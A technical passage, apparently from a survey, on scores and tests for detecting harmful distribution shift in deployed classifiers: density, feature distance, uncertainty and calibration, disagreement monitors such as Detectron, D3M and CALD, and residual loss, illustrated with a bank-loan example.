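Whether a perfect model would also fail depends on whether the two image distributions overlap. If a house number could never occur in the CIFAR-10 distribution, a perfect model would give it zero density, and the high likelihood must be a modelling error. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that poor fit may be part of the cause. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that a house number would have zero density, because even slight random noise on the pixels gives every possible image positive density. Experiments on finite data cannot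 settle this, but a monitor built on one of these flows is wrong either way.

The bank has less to worry about. Kim and colleagues compared a flow with 13 other detectors on all 47 tabular datasets in a standard benchmark. The flow had the highest average AUC, at 0.858, compared with 0.801 for isolation forests. Its AUC was below 0.5 on one dataset, where most of the other detectors also scored below 0.5. They attribute the flow's better performance on tables than on images to tables having fewer variables and weaker correlations between them. When they reduced images to fewer independent components, the AUC for house numbers against one photograph collection rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30. The good results on tables don't refute Le Lan and Dinh, because they show only that the columns people usually record suit the anomalies people usually label.

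Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, proposes adding more noise to images that less closely resemble stored reference images. This raises the entropy of unfamiliar images and so lowers their likelihood. Detection then depends partly on resemblance to the reference images, rather than on density alone.

### Distance in a network's feature space

A classifier's features might supply the missing knowledge, since training selects them for being useful. Li and colleagues tested this with four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The unfamiliar images showed classes outside those 1,000, surface textures, and wild plants and animals.

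To find out how much information the features contained, they trained a linear domain classifier on them, which they call an oracle. An actual detector could not be trained this way, because the unfamiliar images are not available in advance. Even the oracle could not fully separate the harder sets. With the largest network they tried, trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUC for the unseen ImageNet classes was more than 5 points below perfect, and no distance measure on those features can close that gap.

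Irrelevant features cause a second loss. The researchers reduced the features to between 32 and 256 principal components, choosing whichever number gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUC on the unfamiliar images. This raised the AUC by more than 10 points on average. But the 32 components that helped detect unseen ImageNet classes made the score considerably worse at detecting textures and wildlife, so a team would have to know which shift was coming to choose the right features.

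They also found the pattern from the two-bell-curve example in real images. The score improved steadily as they replaced the estimated covariance matrix with a cruder one that treats all directions alike, although this made the density model fit the reference features less well.

*MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for networks that predict the properties of materials, tested whether a more flexible classifier would find differences that the linear oracle misses, and found that a nonlinear classifier gave almost the same results on its data. In two of its five tasks, the linear classifier reached an AUC of about 0.60, compared with 0.52 for the average detector, so better scoring could help a little. In the other three, the linear classifier stayed at about 0.50, so the problem was the features themselves.

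*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) responds to Li and colleagues and shows that some apparent failures come from faulty tests. On a benchmark of scanned documents, a Mahalanobis-type detector had an AUC of 0.326 for memos, which were supposed to be the unfamiliar class. But the network had trained on memos, and the reference data included them, so the detector correctly scored them as ordinary. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUC rose to 0.911. The central finding still held. In 19 clean settings, a classifier with access to labelled examples separated familiar from unfamiliar data with AUCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector fitted to reference data alone matched it.

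Feature distance also depends on the deployed model in ways that have little to do with the data. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 versions of the same network, each trained differently. As accuracy increased, average detection performance first rose and then fell. Retraining a model for accuracy therefore also changes which inputs count as rare, and may make detection worse.

Scores computed on a model's features also depend on what the model attends to. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) reports tests on images with stray ink marks. A density score on the features had an AUC of 0.81 when the ink resembled the part of the image the model relies on, but only 0.56 when it did not. This gap is serious if the aim is to detect any contamination, but it may be partly an advantage if the aim is to detect harm, because ink that the model ignores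 presumably changes fewer predictions. *MOOD* offers some support for this favourable reading, since its detectors' AUCs tended to be higher in settings where the model's error had grown more.

Unfamiliar classes can do great harm without producing unusual features. Li and colleagues trained a small network that recognised aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The network had not been trained to distinguish dogs from cats, so the features of dogs fell almost entirely among those of cats. It misclassified every dog, but the AUC of the Mahalanobis score was only 0.537.

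## Scores that measure the model's uncertainty

With an uncertainty score, "worse" means that the deployed model's prediction is less certain. An ordinary applicant close to the decision boundary therefore scores high, while a very unusual one far from it can score low. These scores are popular partly because most models already output the numbers needed to compute them.

### How to measure uncertainty

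A classifier usually computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The maximum softmax probability, max p_k, is the model's confidence in its answer. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed it as a simple way to spot doubtful predictions. The score is 1 − max p_k, so that higher means worse. Predictive entropy, −Σ p_k log p_k, uses all the probabilities and is highest when they are equal. The energy score, −log Σ exp(z_k), uses the logits z_k directly and is low when at least one of them is large.

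Suppose that the bank's model has three classes (repays on time, repays late, defaults) and gives three applicants these logits.

| | Logits | Probabilities | 1 − confidence | Entropy | Energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 2, 1, 0 | 67%, 24%, 9% | 0.335 | 0.83 | −2.41 |
| Ben | 4, 3, 2 | 67%, 24%, 9% | 0.335 | 0.83 | −4.41 |
| Carla | 2, 1.5, −3 | 62%, 38%, 0.4% | 0.380 | 0.69 | −2.48 |

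Carla is the most uncertain case by confidence but the least uncertain by entropy, because the model has practically ruled out one class for her. Ana and Ben have identical probabilities but different energies, because adding 2 to every logit lowers the energy by 2 without changing the softmax probabilities.

Other scores need more than one set of logits. An ensemble is a group of M models trained separately for the same task. If f_m(x) is the prediction of model m and f̄(x) the average, the ensemble variance is

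(1/M) · Σ_m (f_m(x) − f̄(x))².

For a model that predicts a quantity, such as the money lost on a loan, the score can be the width of its prediction interval, u(x) − l(x), where the interval from l(x) to u(x) should contain the outcome with a stated probability, say 95%. For a random forest, the score can be the standard error of the mean prediction, √Var(f̄(x)). The variance describes how much the forest's average prediction would vary if we redrew the training data and grew the forest again. Software estimates this variance from a single forest by checking how the trees' predictions depend on which observations each tree was trained on.

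### Noise and lack of data

A model can be unsure because the answer varies between cases that look identical (aleatoric uncertainty) or because it has had too little data to learn the answer (epistemic uncertainty). More training data reduce only the second kind. Suppose two models in an ensemble both give one applicant a 50% chance of repaying, while for another applicant one model says 100% and the other 0%. The average is 50% for both applicants, but in the first case the models agree that repayment is a coin toss, and in the second at least one of them has learned something false. For an ensemble, the two parts add up:

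entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + mutual information.

The mutual information, which measures how much the prediction depends on the choice of model, is 0 for the first applicant and 0.69 for the second. Ensemble variance and the forest's standard error are also meant to measure uncertainty from lack of data. A prediction interval should account for both that uncertainty and the randomness in the outcome.

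The kind of uncertainty that matters depends on what the score is for. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that total uncertainty is the best score for predicting a model's errors. The best score for predicting its regret, which is its expected loss beyond that of the best possible predictor, leaves out the noise. The best score for detecting which distribution an input came from is the density ratio.

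They then compared 14 methods on CIFAR-10H, a set of photographs with about fifty human labels each, which give a fair estimate of how ambiguous each photograph is. The methods' ranking for predicting regret correlated at 0.96 with their ranking for predicting errors, but at only 0.18 with their ranking for detecting unfamiliar images similar to the training images, and 0.04 for very different ones. The 0.96 correlation is partly due to the data, because most of the networks' expected loss on these photographs was avoidable. On a set of tree photographs where only 23% of the expected loss was avoidable, the correlation dropped to 0.25.

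### The worked cases

With two classes, confidence and entropy rank applicants in the same order as the closeness score −|x|. If the model's confidence at x is correct under reference conditions, it equals Φ(2|x|), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

| | AUC of the uncertainty score | Average confidence | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 0.5 | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| Case A: inputs crowd at the boundary | 0.705 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
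| Case B: inputs spread out | 0.295 | 92.2% | 92.2% |
| Case C: labels become noisier | 0.5 | 85.2% | 75.0% |
| Case D: a new class appears | 0.45 | 86.7% | 76.7% |

The score correctly flags Case A and not Case B, while the rarity score got both wrong. It misses Case C, as does every score that uses only inputs. In Case D, the model predicts with near certainty that the forgers will repay, so their arrival raises its average confidence while its accuracy falls by 8.5 points.

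An ensemble doesn't necessarily help with the forgers, even though the errors in Case D come from lack of data. If the bank fits the same kind of curve to many resampled versions of its reference loans, the curves differ near the boundary, but all give an applicant at x = 4 a repayment probability of almost 100%. The trees in a forest also give similar predictions, because each one groups such an applicant with the best reference applicants, nearly all of whom repaid.

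The energy score can miss Case A as well, depending on how the model's logits are defined. Many two-class models compute a single number z, which is equivalent to logits of 0 and z. The energy then falls steadily from the worst applicants to the best instead of peaking at the boundary, and its AUC is 0.5 in both Case A and Case B. If the logits are −z/2 and z/2, the predictions are the same but the energy score has the AUCs in the table.

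Interval width fails for another reason. If the bank predicted x + noise instead of its sign, every 95% interval would have a width of 1.96, because the noise has the same spread for every applicant. The AUC would then be 0.5 in all four cases, even though the intervals in Case C would contain the outcome only 67% of the time.

### Ambiguous familiar images and confident wrong answers

Li and colleagues argue that uncertainty about which label to assign differs from uncertainty about whether an input belongs to the reference distribution. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a good classifier should assign them uncertain labels even when they clearly belong to the reference distribution. The uncertainty scores distinguished these photographs from images of unseen classes with AUCs of only about 0.6.

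The scores also often failed to flag unfamiliar images. They did about as well as chance at telling familiar images from pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Across 14 networks and three sets of unfamiliar images, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar ones on average. A small network trained to tell cars from trucks was as confident about dogs as about trucks.

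Li and colleagues also tested several remedies that other researchers had proposed, including these:

- Ensembles and other measures of epistemic uncertainty should be high away from the training data. But as a model sees more familiar data, its parameters become more certain and this uncertainty shrinks. In a test with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as the training set grew, until it was close to that of a single model. The argument is strongest for models like the bank's curve, where data from one region settle the predictions everywhere. More flexible models could go on disagreeing where they have no data.
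- Outlier exposure trains the model to give equal probabilities to every class on a collection of unrelated images. It improved the detection of most new classes, though not of handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar classes. A team that used it to improve its monitor could therefore make the model more fragile under the shifts it worries about.
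- Scale helped, but slowly. At the same 95% threshold, a small network accepted 83% of images from unseen ImageNet classes, and the largest, pretrained on internet-scale data, still accepted 56%. Some models improved abruptly because their pretraining data had included the supposedly unseen classes.

### Predicting errors instead of origin

Arguably, these experiments hold the scores to the wrong standard, because a monitor should catch a model's mistakes, whatever their origin. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) make this case in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. When they brightened photographs, one network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, so a monitor that rejected every brightened image would have discarded four correct answers for every mistake. They also used the known source of each image to simulate a perfect out-of-distribution detector. In most of their experiments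 with new classes, it missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors were on familiar images.

The reply is only half right about the original purpose of uncertainty scores. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using confidence to detect both errors and unfamiliar inputs. It works well for detecting errors on familiar data. On CIFAR-10, a wrong answer had lower confidence than a correct one 93% of the time. Wrong answers still had an average confidence of 80%, so a score can rank cases well even when its values are far too high.

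The reply deals with one of the two failures. A model is more likely to mislabel an ambiguous photograph, so a high score for it is appropriate if the aim is to predict errors. Uncertainty scores may also have suited that aim in an experiment by Li and colleagues, who used a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. At the 95% threshold, a test based on the model's uncertainty scores accepted 95% to 96% of sentence pairs from an unfamiliar dataset, no better than chance. But that dataset, SNLI, uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model may well have judged many of the pairs correctly.

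The striped textures are different because they belong to a new class, so every answer the model gives is wrong. A confident answer is a failure by either standard, as with the forgers in Case D. One response is to score errors and origin separately, as Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) do in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*. They found notable gains when the unfamiliar images were very different from the familiar ones, but only marginal ones when the two were similar.

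### When average confidence tracks accuracy

A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence c, a share c is correct:

P(answer is correct | confidence = c) = c for every c.

When this equation holds, averaging both sides over all answers shows that average confidence equals accuracy. Calibration on the reference sample is not enough, because the equation must also hold on the new sample. It does in Cases A and B, where the model's probability is correct at every x and only the mix of inputs changes. The section after next describes methods that estimate the error rate from confidence.

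A covariate shift can break calibration even though P(Y | X) stays the same. Suppose a model is 80% confident about each applicant in a group, half salaried and half self-employed, and is right about 90% of the salaried and 70% of the self-employed. It is calibrated for the group as a whole. If three-quarters of the group are later self-employed, its accuracy falls to 75%, but its confidence is still 80%. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), reweighting reference cases can correct for such a change, provided that labels depend on inputs as before and the reference data cover the new inputs.

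The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ_j (n_j / n) · |accuracy_j − confidence_j|,

where n_j of the n answers fall into group j. The gap between overall accuracy and average confidence can't exceed the ECE, though it can be smaller if overconfidence in one group offsets underconfidence in another.

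The standard fix for miscalibration is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant T, chosen so that the probabilities fit a held-out sample. In Case C, the model's confidence should be Φ(|x|) instead of Φ(2|x|), so a similar correction, halving the number inside Φ, would work perfectly. But a correction fitted to the held-out reference loans would change nothing, because the model is already calibrated on them.

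### Measurements under shift

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under shift. They applied 80 combinations of distortion and intensity, such as different levels of blur, to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on undistorted images, but the ECE rose considerably as the distortions grew stronger. Ensembles stayed better calibrated under strong distortions, and five models gave most of the benefit. In a simpler test, most methods were confidently wrong when a network trained on digits received images that were not digits.

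Dataset shift can improve the calibration of some newer image models. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports that three recent types of network were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On a newly collected version of the test set, their ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of older networks rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Their ECE fell because shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which partly cancels the initial underconfidence. Temperature scaling removes that underconfidence beforehand, and under the strongest distortions it left one recent network with an ECE 0.034 higher than before the correction. On distorted skin images, calibration got worse as errors increased for both newer and older networks, although one of the newer ones still had the lowest ECE.

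A lower ECE under shift doesn't necessarily make confidence better at showing how far accuracy has dropped. Suppose a model has 86% accuracy and 77% average confidence on the reference sample, and is perfectly calibrated on the new one, with both at 70%. Confidence fell by 7 points while accuracy fell by 16, so a team that watched only confidence would underestimate the drop in accuracy by more than half. A monitor that compares two samples can work even with a large gap between confidence and accuracy, as long as the gap stays constant.

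In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied more realistic shifts, including new scanners, hospitals and countries. They trained 420 models for eight tasks. Ensembles again improved calibration, and so did starting from a large pretrained model. For single models, the most effective correction was to add unrelated texture images to the data used for temperature scaling, about one for every ten familiar images. This often worsened calibration on familiar data and didn't help ensembles. Without such images, temperature scaling can fail to improve calibration. In a test on satellite images with simulated cloud, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it.

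All of these studies changed the images. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that none of the earlier work it reviews, including that of Ovadia and colleagues, tested a shift in the labels with the inputs unchanged, as in Case C.

Language models are often poorly calibrated even before any shift. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports an ECE above 0.3 on mathematical problems for every base model tested, mostly because of overconfidence. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made the overconfidence worse. But training can also improve calibration on unfamiliar tasks. The method in *CALIBER* (2026) trains models on mathematics to give better confidence estimates before and after reasoning. It also improved calibration on GPQA's science questions and TriviaQA's general knowledge questions, though clear errors remained.

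For monitoring, confidence mainly has to be lower on the tasks where the model does worse. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests this by correlating average confidence with accuracy across datasets. After reinforcement learning, the models' stated confidence clustered at a few high values. An extra round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning spread the values out and improved the rank correlation for every training method tested, on both mathematics and general reasoning. Clustering is a particular problem for rank-based tests such as D-SOS. If a model states 95% confidence in nearly every answer, most pairs of old and new answers tie, and the AUC stays close to 0.5 however far accuracy has fallen.

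## Scores that measure disagreement between equally good models

A disagreement score is high where models that fit the reference data equally well make different predictions. Suppose that nearly all of a bank's past borrowers with high incomes also owned their homes. A model that relies on income and a model that relies on home ownership would then predict repayment of those loans about equally well. The two models disagree about a new applicant with a high income and a rented flat, and nothing in the past loans shows which is right. If many such applicants arrive, the bank has no evidence that the model it deployed is the better one for them.

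Ensemble variance also compares models, but those models come from ordinary training and may agree about an unfamiliar case only because they learned the same way. Newer monitors are designed to search for disagreement.

### A definition of harm that needs no labels

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turn this idea into a definition. Let P and Q be the reference and new distributions of inputs, F a class of models, and α a limit on the loss. A covariate shift from P to Q is harmful, relative to F and α, if F contains a set of two or more models such that

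- every model in the set has a loss of at most α on the reference distribution, and
- a random input from Q is more likely than a random input from P to make at least two of them disagree.

The definition doesn't use the labels of the new data, so a monitor can look for harmful shifts without them. Any increase in disagreement counts as harmful, however small. Since the definition depends on F, the same change in applicants can be harmful for one kind of model and benign for another.

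### How Detectron works

Detectron, the test Ginsberg and colleagues built on this definition, tries to construct the disagreeing models. It needs the deployed model, its labelled training data and a batch of unlabelled new inputs.

1. Copy the deployed model and train the copy further. On the reference data, reward it for correct labels, as usual. On the new inputs, reward it for any answer other than the deployed model's.
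2. Stop if the copy's accuracy on separate reference data has dropped by more than 5 points, or after ten passes through the data.
3. Set aside the new inputs on which the copy now disagrees with the deployed model, and train another copy to disagree on the rest. Use up to five copies.
4. Record the share of new inputs on which at least one copy disagreed.
5. Repeat the whole procedure on 100 batches of held-out reference data of the same size. Raise an alarm if the share for the new batch is higher than 95% of the shares for these batches.

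For each new input x, the copy's loss in step 1 is

−(1/(N − 1)) · Σ log g_c(x), summed over every class c except the deployed model's answer,

where N is the number of classes and g_c(x) is the probability that the copy gives to class c. The loss is lowest when the copy rules out the deployed model's answer and spreads its probability evenly over the other classes. With two classes, this is the same as training on reversed labels.

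Each of the n new inputs gets a weight of 1/(n + 1). Suppose a correct answer on a reference case is worth one point and there are 50 new inputs. Each disagreement is then worth 1/51 of a point, so disagreeing on all 50 is worth less than getting one more reference case right. The copy should therefore disagree only where doing so barely lowers its score on the reference data.

Step 5 is necessary because a flexible model can learn to disagree even on familiar inputs, by memorising them as exceptions. Detectron therefore tests whether disagreeing is easier on the new batch. It measures disagreement on the same inputs it trained the copies on, which inflates the result, but the reference batches go through the same procedure and are inflated in the same way. Detectron can therefore use every new case for both training and measurement, which helps when there are only a few.

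A variant averages the probabilities of the deployed model and its copies, calculates the entropy of the average for each input, and uses a KS test to compare the entropies in the two samples. The table shows how often this variant and the best earlier method raised an alarm at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| | Earlier methods, 10 new cases | Detectron, 10 new cases | Earlier methods, 50 new cases | Detectron, 50 new cases |
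| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newly collected photographs (CIFAR-10.1) | 33% | 35% | 74% | 92% |
| Tissue slides from another hospital (Camelyon17) | 42% | 97% | 89% | 100% |
| Heart patients from other databases (UCI Heart Disease) | 15% | 45% | 98% | 100% |

In 2022, these were the best results on all three datasets, and the improvement with ten tissue slides was very large. But all three shifts were harmful. The deployed model's accuracy fell from 87% to 77% on the photographs and from 93% to 81% on the slides, so a detector that flagged every change would have done just as well. Ginsberg and colleagues' theorem has the same limitation, because it shows that enough extra disagreement implies a change in the inputs, not that the model has become less accurate.

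They report more direct evidence from CIFAR-10.1, where the model's accuracy on the images that every copy still agreed about rose as they added copies. The model was therefore more likely to be wrong on the images that the copies disagreed on first.

### D3M

Detectron needs the training data for as long as it runs and has to train new copies for every batch. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) avoids both requirements with D3M, which replaces the extra training with random sampling.

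In D3M, the last layer of the network produces a bell curve for each class's logit instead of a single number, and the deployed model averages over these curves to make its prediction. To measure disagreement, D3M draws logits from the curves for every input in a batch, converts them to probabilities, and draws an answer at random from those probabilities. It records the share of answers that differ from the deployed model's, repeats this process many times, and keeps the highest share. Before deployment, D3M collects these maximum disagreement rates for many batches of held-out reference data. After deployment, it raises an alarm when a new batch's maximum rate is in the top α of the reference rates, for example the top 10%.

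If nothing has changed, the chance of a false alarm is about α, because old and new batches go through the same procedure. The paper also proves that D3M detects harmful shifts from a finite sample and resists false alarms on harmless ones, but only under assumptions about the shift and how the true labels depend on the inputs. Some such assumption is unavoidable because no monitor that uses only inputs, including D3M, can detect Case C.

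D3M is closer to an uncertainty score than its description suggests, because it draws answers at random instead of taking the most likely one. Nguyen and colleagues explain that they do this, and adjust the probabilities with a temperature, because varying only the last layer produced too little disagreement. But if a model gives an applicant a 60% chance of repaying, a random answer will differ from the most likely one 40% of the time, even if the 60% is exactly right and every equally good model gives the same figure. If the bell curves had no width and the temperature were 1, the average disagreement rate would be 1 minus the model's average confidence. D3M would then give the same verdicts as the uncertainty score on the worked cases, and would also miss the forgers in Case D.

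On the three datasets that Ginsberg and colleagues used, D3M detected 74% of the shifts in photographs, 99% of those in tissue slides and 69% of those in heart patients, with 50 new cases each time. The results varied a lot between runs. With 20 heart patients, the detection rate averaged 25%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The comparison with Detectron somewhat favors D3M, because D3M had a false-alarm limit of 10%, while the figures given for Detectron are identical to those that Ginsberg and colleagues reported for the simpler disagreement version at a limit of 5%.

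A test on hospital records is more informative because it includes a harmless shift. The model predicted whether patients in general internal medicine would die within 14 days. After training on data from before 2018, it performed about as well in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When the researchers trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients, its performance clearly fell, and D3M and the other methods detected the change. This is some evidence that D3M responds to harm, though it comes from a single dataset.

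### CALD

The same research group's later monitor, CALD (November 2026), is for tabular foundation models, which learn from millions of synthetic datasets. A bank can give such a model its past loans along with new applications, and the model predicts the new outcomes in a single pass, without training on the bank's data. Training a second such model just to see whether it disagrees would be impractical, so Nguyen and colleagues fine-tune only the decoder, the last part of the network, which turns its internal features into predictions.

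CALD uses an anchor set, which consists of labelled reference cases that are not among the examples given to the model. For each batch of inputs, CALD

1. records the model's current answers;
2. takes a few small training steps (50 in the main experiments) that reduce the sum of the ordinary loss on the anchor set and Detectron's disagreement loss on the batch;
3. records the loss on the anchor set, then restores the original decoder.

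CALD does this with K batches of reference data before deployment and with each new batch afterwards. It raises an alarm if the anchor loss for a new batch is unusually low.

A low anchor loss suggests that the batch differs from the anchor set. The decoder has to change its answers for the batch while still answering the anchor cases correctly. If the batch resembles the anchor set, these goals conflict and the anchor loss stays high. If the batch lies elsewhere in the model's feature space, the decoder can change its answers there without affecting the anchor cases, and the anchor loss falls. CALD pushes for disagreement and measures the resulting drop in accuracy, whereas Detectron limits that drop and measures how much disagreement is possible.

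In symbols, one training step of size η changes the anchor loss by approximately

−η · ‖g_a‖² − η · ⟨g_a, g_e⟩,

where g_a is the gradient of the anchor loss and g_e is the gradient of the disagreement loss. When the goals conflict, the inner product ⟨g_a, g_e⟩ is negative, so the anchor loss falls more slowly or even rises.

The false-alarm guarantee doesn't depend on this explanation. If a new batch comes from the same distribution as the K calibration batches, its anchor loss is equally likely to take any rank among the K + 1 losses. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most

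α + 1/(K + 1).

With α = 5% and K = 50, the bound is 7.0%. It requires independent batches, deterministic fine-tuning, and an anchor set, examples and settings that stay fixed throughout. It doesn't cover the paper's main benchmark results, because the researchers chose a learning rate for each dataset using data they knew had shifted. With a fixed learning rate, the false-alarm rate averaged between 6.4% and 6.8% under four kinds of stress test. Fixing the learning rate reduced the average detection AUC by only 0.005, but for one of the two models tested, the AUC on CIFAR-10.1 fell from 0.996 to 0.769.

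### What CALD's theory covers

A separate theorem states when a shift should lower the anchor loss. In simplified form,

expected loss with a reference batch − expected loss with a new batch ≥ Tη · (γ − εB) − a remainder of order (Tη)².

Here T is the number of training steps, γ is the strength of the conflict on reference batches, and B is a positive constant. ε limits how similar the features of new inputs are to those of anchor cases, where 0 means they are perpendicular. The theorem guarantees a lower anchor loss only if ε < γ/B and the steps are small. It therefore covers only severe shifts, where the new features have almost nothing in common with the old ones.

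Nguyen and colleagues estimated both sides of this condition on ten benchmarks, and it failed on all of them. The estimates of ε ranged from 0.50 to 0.99, while γ/B never exceeded 0.0083 and was negative on eight. They attribute the failure to the theorem's worst-case constants, but those can't fully explain it. Because B is positive, a negative γ/B means that the estimated conflict had the wrong sign before fine-tuning began, and a better constant would not change the sign.

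They then measured the conflict directly by averaging the two gradients over the actual fine-tuning steps. On nine of the ten benchmarks, the goals conflicted less with shifted batches than with reference batches, as the explanation predicts. The difference was smallest for CIFAR-10.1 and reversed for the heart patients. On these two datasets, the anchor loss hardly distinguished old data from new.

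This is good evidence about how CALD detects shifts, but it is not evidence that CALD detects harm. The largest difference was on a harmful shift in photographs of birds, but the next three were on credit, diabetes and bank marketing data, where the paper classifies the shifts as benign. On the diabetes data, the model was 2.3 points more accurate after the shift. In the paper's wider benchmark, CALD was better than other detectors at ignoring benign shifts, but it still flagged some of them.

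### Does disagreement mean harm?

When two models disagree about a case, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree about a share d of the new sample, their error rates must therefore add up to at least d, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which model makes the mistakes.

The worked cases show that disagreement scores depend heavily on which models are allowed. The deployed model predicts 1 when x > 0. In the first case, the other models also have a single cut-off, and their error rate on the reference data may be up to 5 percentage points higher than the deployed model's. Their cut-offs can then lie anywhere between −0.42 and 0.42, so the models disagree only about inputs in that range.

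Now suppose a model may have two cut-offs. It could, for example, predict repayment only for applicants between 0 and an upper limit, which can be as low as 1.64 because only 5% of reference applicants lie above that. Another model could predict repayment for applicants above 0 and also for those below −1.64. The table gives the share of inputs on which at least one allowed model disagrees with the deployed one.

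| | Change in error rate | Disagreement, one cut-off | Disagreement, up to two cut-offs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | – | 32% | 42% |
| Case A: inputs crowd at the boundary | +10.2 points | 59% | 60% |
| Case B: inputs spread out | −7.0 points | 16% | 58% |
| Case C: labels become noisier | +10.2 points | 32% | 42% |
| Case D: a new class appears | +8.5 points | 29% | 48% |

With one cut-off, the score works like the closeness score. It gets Cases A and B right, but in Case D every allowed model predicts that the forgers will repay. Allowing a second cut-off reveals the forgers, because the reference data contain too few applicants near x = 4 to rule out a model that rejects applicants there. But it also raises an alarm in Case B almost as strong as the one in Case A. A model that rejects everyone above 1.64 disagrees with the deployed model on 21% of the new applicants in Case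 B and is wrong about nearly all of them, so its error rate is 28%, compared with 8% for the deployed model.

In Case C, the models agree as much as before, even though all of them have become less accurate. Ginsberg and colleagues exclude such changes by limiting their definition to covariate shift. Strictly speaking, this limit also excludes Case D, because forgers repay less often than honest applicants with the same papers would.

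Ginsberg and colleagues give a similar example, in which the true boundary between two classes is a quadratic curve. Linear models that fit the training data agree about both of two shifted groups of points. Quadratic models disagree about the more distant group, and more flexible models disagree about both. The researchers accept that too simple a class of models will hide harmful shifts, but they expect such models to do badly on held-out reference data too, so that few people would deploy them. Case D is a counterexample. A single cut-off at 0 is the best possible rule for the reference data, so its performance there does not show that the class is too simple for the forgers.

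A class can also be too flexible. If F contained every possible model, the definition would count any change in the distribution of inputs as harmful, as a domain classifier does. Some small region of inputs would have become more common, and F would include a model that reverses the deployed model's answers only in that region. That model's error rate on the reference data would exceed the deployed model's by at most the region's share of those data, so it would stay within α if the region were small enough and α were above the deployed model's error rate. The two models would disagree more often on the new data, which the definition treats as a harmful shift.

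Neural networks can come close to this extreme. When Ginsberg and colleagues varied how long they trained Detectron's copies, the difference in disagreement between old and new photographs peaked after about 50 training batches, then shrank because the copies learned to disagree about nearly everything in both samples. Training length therefore affects which shifts the test detects, although it isn't part of the definition of harm.

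CALD can also raise an alarm where the deployed model is right. In a simulation with two inputs, Nguyen and colleagues moved the data parallel to the decision boundary, which does not make the model less accurate. CALD's ability to detect the change was near chance when the data moved by 0.7 standard deviations, but CALD raised alarms at 2.1 and 7.1 standard deviations.

One could defend such alarms by treating disagreement as a definition of "worse" rather than an estimate of error. Ginsberg and colleagues describe a harmful shift as one that "may weaken" a model's ability to generalise, and ask whether the model can still be trusted on the new data. Under this definition, the alarm in Case B with two cut-offs is reasonable. The bank's error rate has fallen, but the bank now relies much more on answers that few of its past loans support.

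## Scores that measure error, with and without labels

The residual score of an observation is the deployed model's actual loss on it:

s(x, y) = ℓ(f(x), y),

where f(x) is the model's prediction, y the true label and ℓ the loss. Nobody has to guess which inputs will trouble the model, because the score records which ones did. If a wrong answer scores 1 and a right one 0, most pairs of observations tie, and the AUC simplifies to

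AUC = ½ + ½ · (R_new − R_ref).

| | Change in error rate | AUC of the residual score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Case A: inputs crowd at the boundary | +10.2 points | 0.551 |
| Case B: inputs spread out | −7.0 points | 0.465 |
| Case C: labels become noisier | +10.2 points | 0.551 |
| Case D: a new class appears | +8.5 points | 0.543 |

If "worse" means a higher error rate, the residual score classifies all four cases correctly, even Case C. A margin also has the same meaning whatever caused the shift, so a tolerance of five percentage points on the error rate always corresponds to an AUC of 0.525.

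The residual score needs labels, often many of them. With 1,000 labelled cases in each sample, the error rate in Case A rises by 5.8 standard errors, whereas the AUC of the closeness score was 15.9 standard deviations above 0.5. A test of error rates would therefore need more than seven times as many cases to give equally strong evidence in Case A, because it uses only the applicants the model happened to get wrong instead of every applicant near the boundary.

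### Which loss, and whose

The error rate counts all mistakes equally, but some may be more harmful than others. For example, accepting a defaulter might cost the bank ten times as much as refusing a good borrower.

| Per 100 applicants | Defaulters accepted | Good borrowers refused | Error rate | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference sample | 3 | 12 | 15% | 42 |
| New sample | 6 | 5 | 11% | 65 |

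The error rate has fallen by four points, but the cost has risen by more than half. A monitor that tracks the error rate would show an improvement, while one that tracks cost would raise an alarm. More labels would not resolve the disagreement, because each monitor correctly measures its own loss.

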